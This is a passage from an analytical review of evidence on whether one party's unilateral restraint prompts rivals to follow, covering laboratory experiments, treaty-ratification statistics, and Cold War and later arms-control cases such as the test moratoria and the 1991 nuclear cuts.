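Followers responded more to a leader's restraint when it was costly than to the same restraint when it was free. For each token the leader held back, the average follower held back 0.20 when restraint cost the leader something and 0.08 when it did not. Of the 76 followers, 53 copied the leader's exact choice more often in the costly rounds and 15 did so more often in the free ones. But leaders held back less when restraint was costly, putting 14.8 tokens into pollution in the first ten rounds, compared with 10.6 when it was free. The two effects cancelled out, and followers polluted about equally, at 15.5 tokens in the costly rounds and 15.2 in the free ones.

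Even the stronger response left the leader worse off. In *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, an earlier report on the same game, van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) calculated that a leader breaks even only if each follower holds back at least half a token for every token the leader holds back. At 0.20 tokens per follower, the leader recovers two-fifths of the cost.

Van der Heijden and Moxnes attribute the effect of the leader's cost to a dislike of inequality. A follower who pollutes while the leader makes a sacrifice comes out ahead and feels bad about it, but feels less bad if the leader sacrificed nothing. On this explanation, the sacrifice did not work as a costly signal. The explanation also limits the result, because a government that sees its rival as a threat is unlikely to feel guilty about coming out ahead.

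A leader's very large sacrifice seems to influence followers little more than a smaller one. The instructed leaders in the 2003 study put only 3.1 tokens into pollution, while the ordinary leaders in the later study, who faced the same costs as their followers, put in 14.8. Yet the followers' averages over the first ten rounds were almost identical, at 15.4 and 15.5 respectively. Van der Heijden and Moxnes infer that two nations each making half the sacrifice would probably achieve more than one making the full sacrifice. These figures come from separate experiments, although both recruited from the same student population at about the same time.

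This gives some indirect support to Osgood's graduated steps, since a leader who gains little from a grand gesture might as well start with a modest one. It is not a test of his strategy, because these leaders did not announce a series of steps in advance or promise larger ones if followers responded. When restraint was free, 11 of the 19 leaders instead began with the largest possible step, no pollution at all, and over the following rounds leaders on average drifted towards their followers' level.

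### When the leader knows something the followers do not

A first mover may also persuade others by revealing what it knows, as in Hermalin's model. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated this effect from reciprocity in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and changed partners after every round, though they met the same few partners again later. Each could take 40 pence or contribute to a joint project that paid each partner 0, 30 or 60 pence per contribution, with equal probability. One partner, the leader, always knew the value. The researchers varied whether the follower also knew it and whether the follower saw the leader's choice.

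Letting the follower see the leader's choice raised total contributions by about 50% when only the leader knew the project's value, but had no significant effect when both players knew it. The differences were clearest when the project was worth 30 pence. Contributing then left the contributor 10 pence worse off and the partner 30 pence better off, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| Share contributing when the project is worth 30 pence | Follower cannot see the leader's choice | Follower sees it |
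|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knows the value: leaders | 15% | 75% |
| Only the leader knows the value: followers | 29% | 64% |
| Both know the value: leaders | 16% | 27% |
| Both know the value: followers | 27% | 9% |

The last row shows that visibility can reduce contributions. Followers who knew the value never contributed after a leader had declined, and most leaders declined. When a leader contributed, a third of the followers contributed too. At that rate, leaders broke even on average, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 30 pence is worth the 10 pence they lost by contributing.

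Followers who did not know the project's value had a selfish reason to copy the leader. If leaders contribute only when the project is worth 30 or 60 pence, a follower who sees a contribution can infer that the project is worth 45 pence on average, which is more than the 40 pence from keeping the money. Across all rounds, uninformed followers copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals. Leaders and followers both earned more than they did when the leader's choice was hidden from the follower.

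A difference in design may explain the apparent conflict between the meta-analyses and Potters' experiment, which found no effect with full information. Potters' players kept changing partners, whereas Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only experiments with fixed groups, where reciprocity has more chance to work. States and large companies resemble the fixed groups in that they face the same rivals year after year.

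The signalling result is harder to apply outside the experiment. A leader in the Nottingham experiment could gain nothing by luring a partner into a worthless project, because the project paid the leader nothing either, but an AI company that pauses may gain from a false alarm. Potters and colleagues also note that their game had a single equilibrium, which was efficient and equally good for both players, and that signalling worked less well in a more complicated game without those features.

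### From students to governments and companies

The students in Nottingham earned £11.52 on average, and those in Norway about $15, in sessions of about an hour. A player who leads when no one follows loses only a little money. A government in the same position may fear for its security, and a company may lose its market, so both have more reason to be cautious.

A leader's actions are also much easier to observe in these experiments. Each player sees the leader's exact choice, while a state may see that its rival has stopped testing weapons without knowing what work continues in its weapons laboratories. A company can see that a competitor has delayed a release, but usually not whether training has stopped. Players in these games also cannot bind their later choices, so a leader who was generous in round one can pollute in round two. Van der Heijden and Moxnes suggest that irreversible treaties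 might prevent followers from gradually returning to their earlier behavior, but their experiment did not include such treaties.

Most of the games also give every player the same payoffs and weight, so no player corresponds to a main rival. A group average of 48% may come from two generous followers and one who gives almost nothing. That would be a reasonable result for a common pot, but a failure for a ban on a weapon that only the third player has. Leaders are also chosen at random, which helps establish cause and effect, but real first movers choose to go first, and others may ask why they did.

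Finally, laboratory players can make commitments without anyone else's approval, while an American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify an arms control treaty. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) examines what presidents must give up to win those votes. It uses a formal model and four treaty histories rather than an experiment.

In the model, the president knows whether the adversary can be trusted, but most legislators do not. A hawkish president would not cut arms unless it was safe, so the proposal reassures legislators. A dovish president might want to cut arms even if the adversary cheated, so the same proposal gives them little evidence that cuts are safe. The dovish president therefore needs the endorsement of a defence specialist in Congress, preferably a hawkish one, and can get it by making concessions on other matters. Other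 senators may know about the concessions and still believe the endorsement, because a sufficiently hawkish specialist would not endorse an unsafe treaty in return for them.

The histories fit this pattern. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush easily won ratification of their treaties with Moscow. Jimmy Carter nearly won Senate support for his by offering higher defence spending, until a series of crises made the Soviet Union look less trustworthy and the concessions needed for ratification too large. Barack Obama secured ratification of New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, by agreeing to a major modernisation of the American arsenal. Four cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as opposition senators wanting to deny a president of the other party a victory. The model allows for that motive, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish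 from hawkishness.

For a rival deciding whether to follow, the deals a president makes to win legislators' support matter as much as the vote. If the president wins support for one limit by agreeing to build more of something else, the rival sees restraint in one category and expansion in another. All four treaties also came with Russian or Soviet concessions that the president could show to the Senate. A president seeking support for unilateral restraint has no such concessions to show and would presumably have to offer legislators more.

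Voters played a smaller part. Just before the Senate vote on New START, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans supported the treaty, although 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing. This is a problem for the idea that public commitments bind leaders, because people who have barely heard of a commitment are unlikely to punish a president for abandoning it. Those who can punish a president for backing down may be mainly senators and defence specialists.

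## Statistical studies of who ratifies after whom

Treaty records cover governments, which laboratory experiments leave out. Researchers use the date each state ratified each treaty to test whether one ratification makes the next more likely. Most of this research is on environmental treaties. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa) surveys it and puts the number of international environmental agreements at more than 3,000.

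The usual method is survival analysis, which estimates how long an event takes to happen. The analyst follows each state from the year a treaty opens until the year the state ratifies, and estimates its chance of ratifying in each year, given that it has not done so yet. A state that is still outside when the data end counts as one that waited at least that long. A simple version of the model is

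log(h / (1 − h)) = a + bX + ρW.

Here h is the state's chance of ratifying in a given year, a sets the baseline, X is the state's own characteristics, such as income and form of government, and b is their effect. W is the share of other states that have already ratified. The analyst can weight those states by distance to test the influence of neighbours, by trade to test the influence of trading partners, or by alliance or rivalry. A positive ρ means that states are more likely to ratify once others have. If ρ is 1, for example, a state with a 5% chance of ratifying when none of its neighbours have ratified has a 12.5% chance when all of them have.

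### How a common shock can look like influence

ρ can be positive even if states did not influence one another. Suppose two regions have 25 states each, and no government pays attention to what the others do. Each state normally has a 20% chance per year of ratifying a treaty on chemical safety. Then a factory accident in one region alarms voters there and raises the chance for each state in that region to 40% for two years.

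| | Region with the accident | Other region |
|---|---|---|
| States that ratify in year 1 | 10 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Share of the region that has ratified when year 2 begins | 40% | 20% |
| Remaining states that ratify in year 2 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 20 |
| Chance of ratifying in year 2 | 40% | 20% |

There is no peer effect here, but an analyst who has not heard of the accident could infer a strong one, because states with twice as many ratifying neighbours were twice as likely to ratify.

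An analyst who knows about the accident can add it to X. That works only if the data include some states that had an accident but few ratifying neighbours, or no accident but many ratifying neighbours. Many shocks, such as a private assurance between diplomats, are harder to observe than an accident. According to Bellelli and colleagues, researchers typically use past ratifications instead of current ones to reduce the risk that two states are influencing each other at the same time. This would not help in the example, because the accident also caused the earlier ratifications.

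### Peer effects in environmental treaties

*A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010) is one of the broadest studies, covering 180 countries and 255 environmental treaties. It found that a country's links with the rest of the world had a stronger and more positive effect on ratification than domestic factors such as income and democracy, except that integration into the world economy made ratification less likely. Countries were especially likely to ratify after others in the same region or income group had done so. But these countries are also the most likely to share an accident, a recession or an aid programme, so they may have ratified for a common reason rather than because others had.

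Bellelli's *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (2023) addresses a different flaw in earlier large studies, which treated every country as a possible member of every treaty and so made regional agreements look less popular than they are. It identifies the states that could actually join each of 258 agreements. In the version the survey describes, a state's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80% if all its neighbours ratify.

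That figure is large, but it is the combined effect of all of a state's neighbours. If a state has eight neighbours and each contributes equally, the first to ratify raises the state's probability of ratifying by about 10%, for example from 5% a year to 5.5%. A cascade could still build, since each new member raises the probability further. But the early ratifications would come slowly, and years could easily pass before another state followed the first mover.

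Some of what looks like following is probably a response to pressure. The survey describes Schneider and Urpelainen's study of the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on genetically modified organisms that the European Union supported and the United States opposed. The more a country depended economically or diplomatically on one of the two powers, the more closely its decision matched that power's position. Other European neighbours hoped that ratifying the treaties the EU favoured would bring them aid, market access or even membership. These governments did act because of a larger power's position, but an offer of market access might have persuaded them just as well if that power had bound itself last.

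Ratification data also provide little evidence on whether credibility matters, because every state that ratifies a treaty takes on roughly the same legal commitment. Comparing treaties gives some indirect evidence. A later study by Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker compared 200 environmental agreements and found that stricter obligations reduced participation, while stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. Leinaweaver compared 55 and found that agreements attracted more ratifications if they had precise targets and required a minimum number of members before entering into force. Bellelli and colleagues suggest that these features made the commitment more credible. A minimum number also protects states that ratify before their rivals, because they aren't bound until enough others join. So credibility seems to encourage ratification, while more burdensome obligations seem to discourage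 it. However, the burden in these studies falls on followers as well as the first mover, so none of them isolates the effect of a sacrifice that only the first mover makes.

### The Montreal Protocol as a game

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models a government's decision to join a treaty, whereas survival models describe a pattern without explaining why a government would wait. He applies the model to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In each period, every government outside the treaty decides whether to join. The net benefit of joining rises over time, so the main question is when to join.

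For example, suppose membership is worth −10 to a government at the start and gains 2 each year. If other countries' membership doesn't affect that value, the government joins after five years, when the value reaches zero. If their membership adds 1, the government joins after four and a half years. Economists call such ratifications strategic complements, because each one makes the others more attractive. If their membership subtracts 1, perhaps because they are already repairing the ozone layer without the government's help, the government joins after five and a half years. The ratifications are then strategic substitutes, as in Hoel's model of emissions cuts.

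Wagner estimated that countries ratified the Montreal Protocol sooner because others had ratified it. On average, this effect shortened the time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days, which implies that countries would otherwise have taken a little under five years. Trade ties seem to account for most of the effect, shortening the time by an estimated 11%. Reputation, links to other negotiations and a sense of fairness had smaller effects.

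The obvious explanation for the importance of trade is that the protocol restricted members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, so each new member shrank the market open to outsiders. The estimate supports the idea that others follow when a treaty makes staying out expensive. It does not show that they would have followed an example without the trade restrictions. It also does not show that any country joined because of others when it would otherwise have stayed out for good, since the 208 days are a difference in timing and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified.

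The estimate also depends on the model. The data contain one ratification date per country, and separating influence from a general trend depends largely on the assumption that benefits rise steadily. An earlier analysis of the same protocol, using a different method, found little evidence that countries responded to their largest trading partners. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extends the approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In its model, countries can leave as well as join, and they are uncertain how much they would gain from others' ratification.

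### Governments and armed groups

Unlike most environmental treaties, the campaign against landmines involves enemies, because the two sides in a civil war can each renounce the weapon. Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, so since 2000 a non-governmental organisation called Geneva Call has offered armed groups a separate pledge that has similar terms and provides for inspections. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues studied governments' decisions to join the treaty together with armed groups' decisions to sign the pledge. Their data run to 2009 and contain 666 observations, each covering one government and one armed group in one year.

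In their model, the government decides first whether to sign, and the armed group decides second. If only the group signs, the government gets another chance to sign. Both sides then decide whether to keep any promise they have made. The group never signs after the government in this model, because it already benefits from whatever restraint the government shows. The government signs after the group if the damage to its reputation from refusing would outweigh the disadvantages of signing, whether or not it expects the group to keep its word.

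Governments ratified more often after an armed group had signed, in 8.8% of cases compared with 3.4% when no group had. But the first percentage is based on only three ratifications and the second on five. If the groups' signatures had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. The three ratifications also seem to come from only two governments, those of Sudan and Iraq, with Iraq counted twice because two Iraqi groups had signed. Iraq joined the treaty in 2007, after the 2003 invasion had replaced its government. In five other countries, including India and Iran, armed groups had signed by 2009 but the government had not.

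The evidence is too thin to support Gleditsch and colleagues' conclusion that governments' decisions seem to depend notably on whether armed groups have signed. Their statistical model of governments that sign second has eight observations, and none of its estimates is distinguishable from zero. A clearer but still tentative result is that governments that had used mines were less likely to ratify, with odds about a third of those for other governments.

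Unlike most ratification research, this study also measures behaviour, recording whether each side used mines in a given year. Governments that had ratified used mines less, but governments that do not use mines are also more likely to ratify. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated effect of ratification shrank only slightly, from −0.65 to −0.55, while its margin of error nearly doubled. They interpret this as the effect disappearing, but it is safer to conclude that the data can't show whether ratification reduces mine use.

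The results for armed groups were stronger. A group that signed its own pledge became less likely to use mines. If it previously had an even chance of using them in a given year, the estimate implies that signing reduced the chance to about 16%. But a group was more likely to use mines if its government had ratified the treaty, which is the opposite of following the government's lead. With ratification, the same even chance would rise to about 79%.

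One possible reason is that groups took advantage of the government's restraint, but this is doubtful because there is only weak evidence that ratification restrained governments. Another is that governments were more likely to ratify during fighting, when groups also lay more mines, although the model is meant to account for active conflict. The measure is also crude because it counts bombs that a person sets off by remote control, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not prohibit, so a group could keep its promise and still appear in the data as a user.

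### Disarmament by nuclear powers and restraint by others

Supporters of leading by example in nuclear arms control argue that when nuclear powers cut their own arsenals, other states become more willing to forgo nuclear weapons and to act against states that seek them. They often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, in which the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Sceptics reply that governments base these decisions on nearby threats and the protection their allies offer, and that the number of American warheads hardly matters. An intermediate view is that the link exists only for some states and some kinds of cooperation.

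The history of nuclear weapons alone is consistent with any view of whether one country's restraint leads others to follow. The American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000 in 2023. Over the same period, South Africa gave up its bombs, while India, Pakistan and North Korea tested theirs.

Statistical studies also have trouble showing whether the size of the American arsenal affects other countries' decisions to build nuclear weapons. The arsenal's size in a given year is the same for every other country, so a dataset of 190 countries over 50 years has 9,500 observations but only 50 values for arsenal size. Those values change slowly, and the steepest cuts came with the end of the Cold War, which altered the security of many countries at once. Only ten states are known or widely believed to have built nuclear weapons, so a study that found no effect might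 have had too few cases to detect one.

An average can also hide effects that differ between groups of countries. Suppose American cuts make each of 60 countries one percentage point less likely to start a weapons programme, because the treaty now seems fairer to them, and make each of 30 allies two points more likely to start one, because they feel less protected. The average effect is zero, although the cuts affected all 90 countries. A useful test would have to separate these groups in advance, which would leave even fewer cases in each.

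Votes and ratifications are more numerous than weapons programmes, but they are weaker evidence of restraint. Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to interpret because the United States and the Soviet Union pressed some of their clients to join and offered others rewards. If several allies of one superpower ratified within a few years of each other, a survival model that weights states by alliance would find a peer effect, even if each ally was responding separately to the superpower. India's 1974 nuclear test was another common shock, since every government still outside the treaty had to consider it at the same time.

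Very few ratifications come from states that had to give up a weapon they possessed. Critics of the Mine Ban Treaty point out that most of its signatories held no stocks of mines when they ratified. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, about 5% of a sample of 180. If the other 171 copied their neighbours and those nine ignored everyone, a model that weights states equally would still show a strong peer effect. Five of the nine belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as recognised nuclear powers, so joining did not require them to disarm. Three others are outside the treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. South Africa is the only state that built nuclear weapons and then joined the treaty without them.

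## Case histories: one power holds back and its rival answers

Ratification dates show only when governments acted, but diaries, memoranda and records of telephone calls sometimes also show why. These records are especially useful for the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had an obvious main rival.

*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) uses the term "reciprocal unilateral measures" for steps the United States and the Soviet Union took outside treaties. One rival acts, rather than just stating a position, without any written obligation to the other. It may hope to reduce tension, prompt a similar step from the other side, or merely save money without becoming less safe. The paper lists nine important attempts between 1953 and 1992 and finds that most of the successful ones were conditional. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example,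 the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey once the Soviet Union had removed its own from Cuba. A condition protects a leader from critics at home, and the private talks that usually accompany it make the rival's response easier to predict.

Their list omits the test moratorium that Gorbachev began in 1985, which the United States never matched. It includes an earlier moratorium that shows how conditional restraint can break down. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did too. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, recounts that seven months and many hurried tests passed before the arrangement was firmly in place. It then held for nearly three years while negotiators failed to agree on inspections for a permanent ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, citing French tests as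 justification, and the United States soon did the same.

### The test moratorium of 1985–87

Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for less than five months when he wrote to Reagan on 28 July 1985 to announce a new halt to nuclear testing. It would run from 6 August to 1 January, and longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt anyway, in January, May and August 1986 and again in January 1987. It ended after an American test that February.

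How much the Soviet Union gave up is disputed. Its programme to modernise strategic weapons had slowed, and Bidgood and Revill cite the nuclear historian Pavel Podvig's finding that the country started only one new programme in the 1980s. Some American officials also believed that it had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the halt.

Washington had two kinds of reason for refusing to join. The first was the suspicion that the halt was propaganda and might end as abruptly as the one of 1958–61. Gorbachev deepened this suspicion by sending his letter only a day before Soviet television reported the halt. Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, called this typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected". The Americans were just as concerned with publicity. They hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada so that they could present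 it as a counter to what one memorandum called "the Soviet ploy". The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

The second kind of reason would have applied even if Washington had fully trusted Gorbachev. Since 1981 the United States had been building new bombers, land-based missiles and sea-launched cruise missiles. Reagan also refused to trade away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence plan, and some of his officials suspected that the moratorium was meant to constrain it. A Soviet briefing paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggests that their suspicion was reasonable, since it explains how limits on testing could hold back American work on such weapons. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing as long as its security relied on nuclear weapons.

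A government that holds this view is in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, not the assurance game. The extensions may have made Gorbachev more believable, but they did not address Reagan's main objection.

The moratorium may have had delayed effects. Experts from the two sides met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 their governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing. In 1988 each side visited the other's test site, and they then carried out a joint verification experiment. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped by reviving the subject.

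That credit is uncertain, because Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, ten months before Gorbachev's announcement. Throughout, his administration wanted better verification for those two treaties. The result was therefore closer to Reagan's aim than to Gorbachev's proposal, and it allowed both countries to keep testing. The moratorium's effect on opinion is easier to accept. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, found that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few officials in the administration.

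A parallel case suggests why opinion could matter. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. Gorbachev later continued a halt to testing them and asked the United States to reciprocate. Reagan refused, and his administration carried out a test in 1985. But Congress controlled the funding, so it could reciprocate without him. It then barred spending on tests against objects in space for a year, on condition that the Soviet Union kept to its halt. Bunn and Holloway report that Congress maintained some form of this restriction until 1995.

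### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones intended for use on or near a battlefield. He would do so whatever Moscow did, but he invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev announced his response eight days later. Both leaders referred to START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons they had signed in July.

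| | United States, 27 September | Soviet Union, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched ones | Eliminate artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air defence warheads and destroy some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy some |
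| Forces on alert | Stand down bombers and the missiles due to go under START | Stand down bombers and 503 long-range missiles |
| Programmes cancelled | Two mobile long-range missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | A small mobile long-range missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
| Further steps | One command for all strategic forces | One command for all strategic forces; cuts below START limits; no nuclear tests for a year |

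Bush planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 more, while observers expected the Soviet measures to cover more than 10,000. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the exchange removed perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service.

Much of this required little sacrifice from the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported at the time that NATO had already called for talks on removing short-range nuclear weapons from Europe. Bush's national security adviser had wanted to ban nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s, and some in the navy also wanted them gone. The government had already dropped plans to modernise its nuclear artillery shells and tactical missiles, and the budget deficit had reached $200 billion. The cuts did involve some sacrifice, since Defense Secretary Dick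 Cheney objected that weapons stationed abroad were essential for reassuring allies.

The United States also kept ways to reverse its withdrawal. It implicitly reserved the right to return the weapons to its ships in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It did not decide to retire the last warheads for its naval cruise missiles until 2010, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*.

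The Soviet Union gave up more weapons, but many of them were already a burden. It had begun to withdraw tactical warheads from its non-Russian republics before Bush spoke. The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, which reposts a declassified CIA paper, notes that some of the missiles Gorbachev took off alert were already inactive. A Soviet official estimated that the package would save about 11 billion roubles during a deepening economic crisis. Gorbachev's advisers seriously considered a more painful step, scrapping the entire bomber force, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected it.

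It is also unclear how far one side was following the other. After hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power in August 1991, Bush's team worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Sokov and Potter find that Moscow responded for much the same reasons that Washington had acted, the most important being control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Both governments were therefore reacting to the same danger. Bush may even have been following Gorbachev, since his initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years before, according to the National Security Archive (2016).

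Even so, Bush's speech probably shaped the Soviet decision. Gorbachev responded within days, with a list that resembled the one Bush had suggested. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that many senior officials doubted the American offer was genuine and that others had to persuade them to respond. Without the speech, the Soviet Union would probably have pulled back many of these weapons anyway, but more slowly and without as clear a public promise to destroy them.

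It is easier to tell whether the United States kept its promises than whether the Soviet Union did. The US stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years, mostly because of the tactical cuts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. The two sides had not agreed on a way to verify the Soviet cuts. In November 1991 the CIA doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out, according to an assessment published by the Center for History and New Media. NTI still considers compliance hard to determine.

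The measures were quick partly because they were not binding. A 1961 American law barred the government from committing the country to militarily significant arms cuts except by treaty or an act of Congress. Bush made no such commitment, and Bunn and Rhinelander (1997) point out in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* that neither side's measures went to a legislature. He therefore avoided the concessions that presidents usually make to win senators' votes. If he had tried to bind the United States first, Gorbachev might have waited months or years for an offer he could answer, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the end of December.

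### A second test moratorium

The year-long halt to testing in Gorbachev's package can be compared unusually closely with the similar halt he had offered six years earlier. He probably gave up less the second time, since the Soviet Union had not tested since 1990. Yet it was the second halt that helped prompt the American law of October 1992.

After an initial pause, that law allowed only tests of the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and it banned all American testing after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The limited tests never took place, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to pay for them and President Clinton then decided that the weapons were safe enough without them. Britain also stopped, because it tested at the American site. China and France kept testing until 1996, when they signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty along with the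 United States, Russia and Britain.

The main changes between the first halt, which failed, and the second, which succeeded, were on the American side. The Cold War was over, most of Reagan's new weapons were finished, and Congress rather than the president took the initiative. A larger sacrifice cannot explain the second halt's success.

### Biological weapons: a treaty and a secret programme

When Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, he ordered the military to plan the disposal of its stocks and limited future work to defence. He thought he was giving up little. His scientific advisers had reported that the weapons acted slowly, were unpredictable and deteriorated in storage, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". Tests had made the army more confident that a large biological attack would work, but the United States was keeping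 its chemical weapons, and its nuclear arsenal was already a far more reliable deterrent.

The United States gave up little, but it made the decision hard to reverse. From 1971 it openly destroyed the stocks and converted the plants. It published more about its research, and the Soviet health minister toured a converted facility at its invitation. Bidgood and Revill call this demonstrative verification, in which a state shows its compliance without waiting for an agreement on inspections.

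The Soviet Union followed, at least on paper. It had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs that it might accept a separate treaty on biological weapons. By March 1971 it had submitted a draft of one. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons.

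Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed much of a growing weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Judged by the number of signatures, the American renunciation would be one of the most successful first moves in the history of arms control, even though the main rival had expanded the activity that the treaty banned.

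The convention has no inspection system, so a state could sign it without complying. The American and Soviet negotiators had greatly weakened the original British draft. Even inspections might not have settled whether states were complying. Christopher Park, who contributed to the annex of Bidgood and Revill's study, notes that much work on dangerous microbes has both peaceful and military uses, so more openness doesn't always increase confidence.

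Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to gain an advantage while the United States held back, or they may never have believed that it was holding back. Sergei Rogov, who directed a leading Soviet and later Russian institute on American affairs, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have trusted American assurances whatever proof it received. If he is right, even destroying the weapons and opening the plants was not enough to convince the Soviet military. If Soviet leaders were instead tempted to cheat for an advantage, more American openness would not have helped.

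### Recent pledges on satellites and missiles

The United States gave up little with its anti-satellite pledge of April 2022. It may still own ground-launched missiles that can destroy satellites, and may test them without hitting anything. It had not shot down a satellite since 2008, and debris from destructive tests threatens American satellites along with everyone else's.

Some three dozen other states have joined the United States in its 2022 pledge not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. In December of that year, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the pledge by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. But none of the three other states that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile has joined. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

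Tong Zhao, another contributor to the annex, argues that Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible proposal more strongly if it comes from Washington than from a third country, and suggests that states outside the rivalry should take the lead. Russia has its own initiative, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, which it has put before the UN every year since 2014. In 2025, two more states made that promise, and Italy proposed that states consider making the anti-satellite commitment legally binding.

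Russia has had no more success as a first mover. In February 2019, a day after the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States was leaving because it believed Russia had already broken the treaty, and it showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, also writing in the annex, thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he acknowledges the argument that Russia simply lacked the capacity to build more missiles.

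### Britain's naval cuts of 1906–08

In an older case, the rival sped up. Britain's outgoing Conservative government had planned in 1905 to start four large warships a year. The Liberals who replaced it, hoping to save money and encourage disarmament, started three in 1906, three in 1907 and two in 1908. They would have dropped the third ship of 1907 if that year's peace conference at The Hague had agreed to limit arms. Germany refused to discuss limits there, and in 1908 it amended its navy law to raise its own rate from three large ships a year to four. The British public panicked, and in 1909 the government approved eight ships.

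Britain risked little at first by cutting its battleship programme. It had just launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and it was well ahead in building the new type. Parliament could also restore the programme in any year's budget, as it later did. Germany's naval leaders had their own reasons for building faster, including a wish to keep the shipyards busy, so the British cuts may not have caused the German increase. But the cuts did not prevent it, and they made it easier for Germany to close the gap with Britain, as it wanted to do.

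### Testing the condition of cost and credibility

The comparison also includes the Soviet troop cuts announced in 1988, because the first mover made an obvious sacrifice. That December, Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The withdrawals went further than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. The ratings below of how much each first mover gave up are rough.

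| First move | Cost to the first mover | What undoing it took | Response of the main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| British naval cuts, 1906–08 | Low | The next budget | Built faster |
| US biological renunciation, 1969 | Low | Rebuilding stocks and plants | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Moderate, but disputed | A decision | Kept testing |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | High | Raising new forces and returning them to Eastern Europe | Made smaller concessions and negotiated a treaty |
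| US tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Low | A decision, or rebuilding what it had destroyed | Announced similar cuts in eight days |
| Soviet test halt, 1991 | Low | A decision | Stopped testing a year later |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | A statement | Refused |

The size of the sacrifice does not separate the successes from the failures. Both of the close matches followed steps that required little sacrifice, while a 19-month test halt, maintained even as the United States kept testing, went unmatched. The difficulty of reversing a step does not separate them either, since the biological renunciation was among the hardest to reverse and the Soviet test halt of 1991 was among the easiest.

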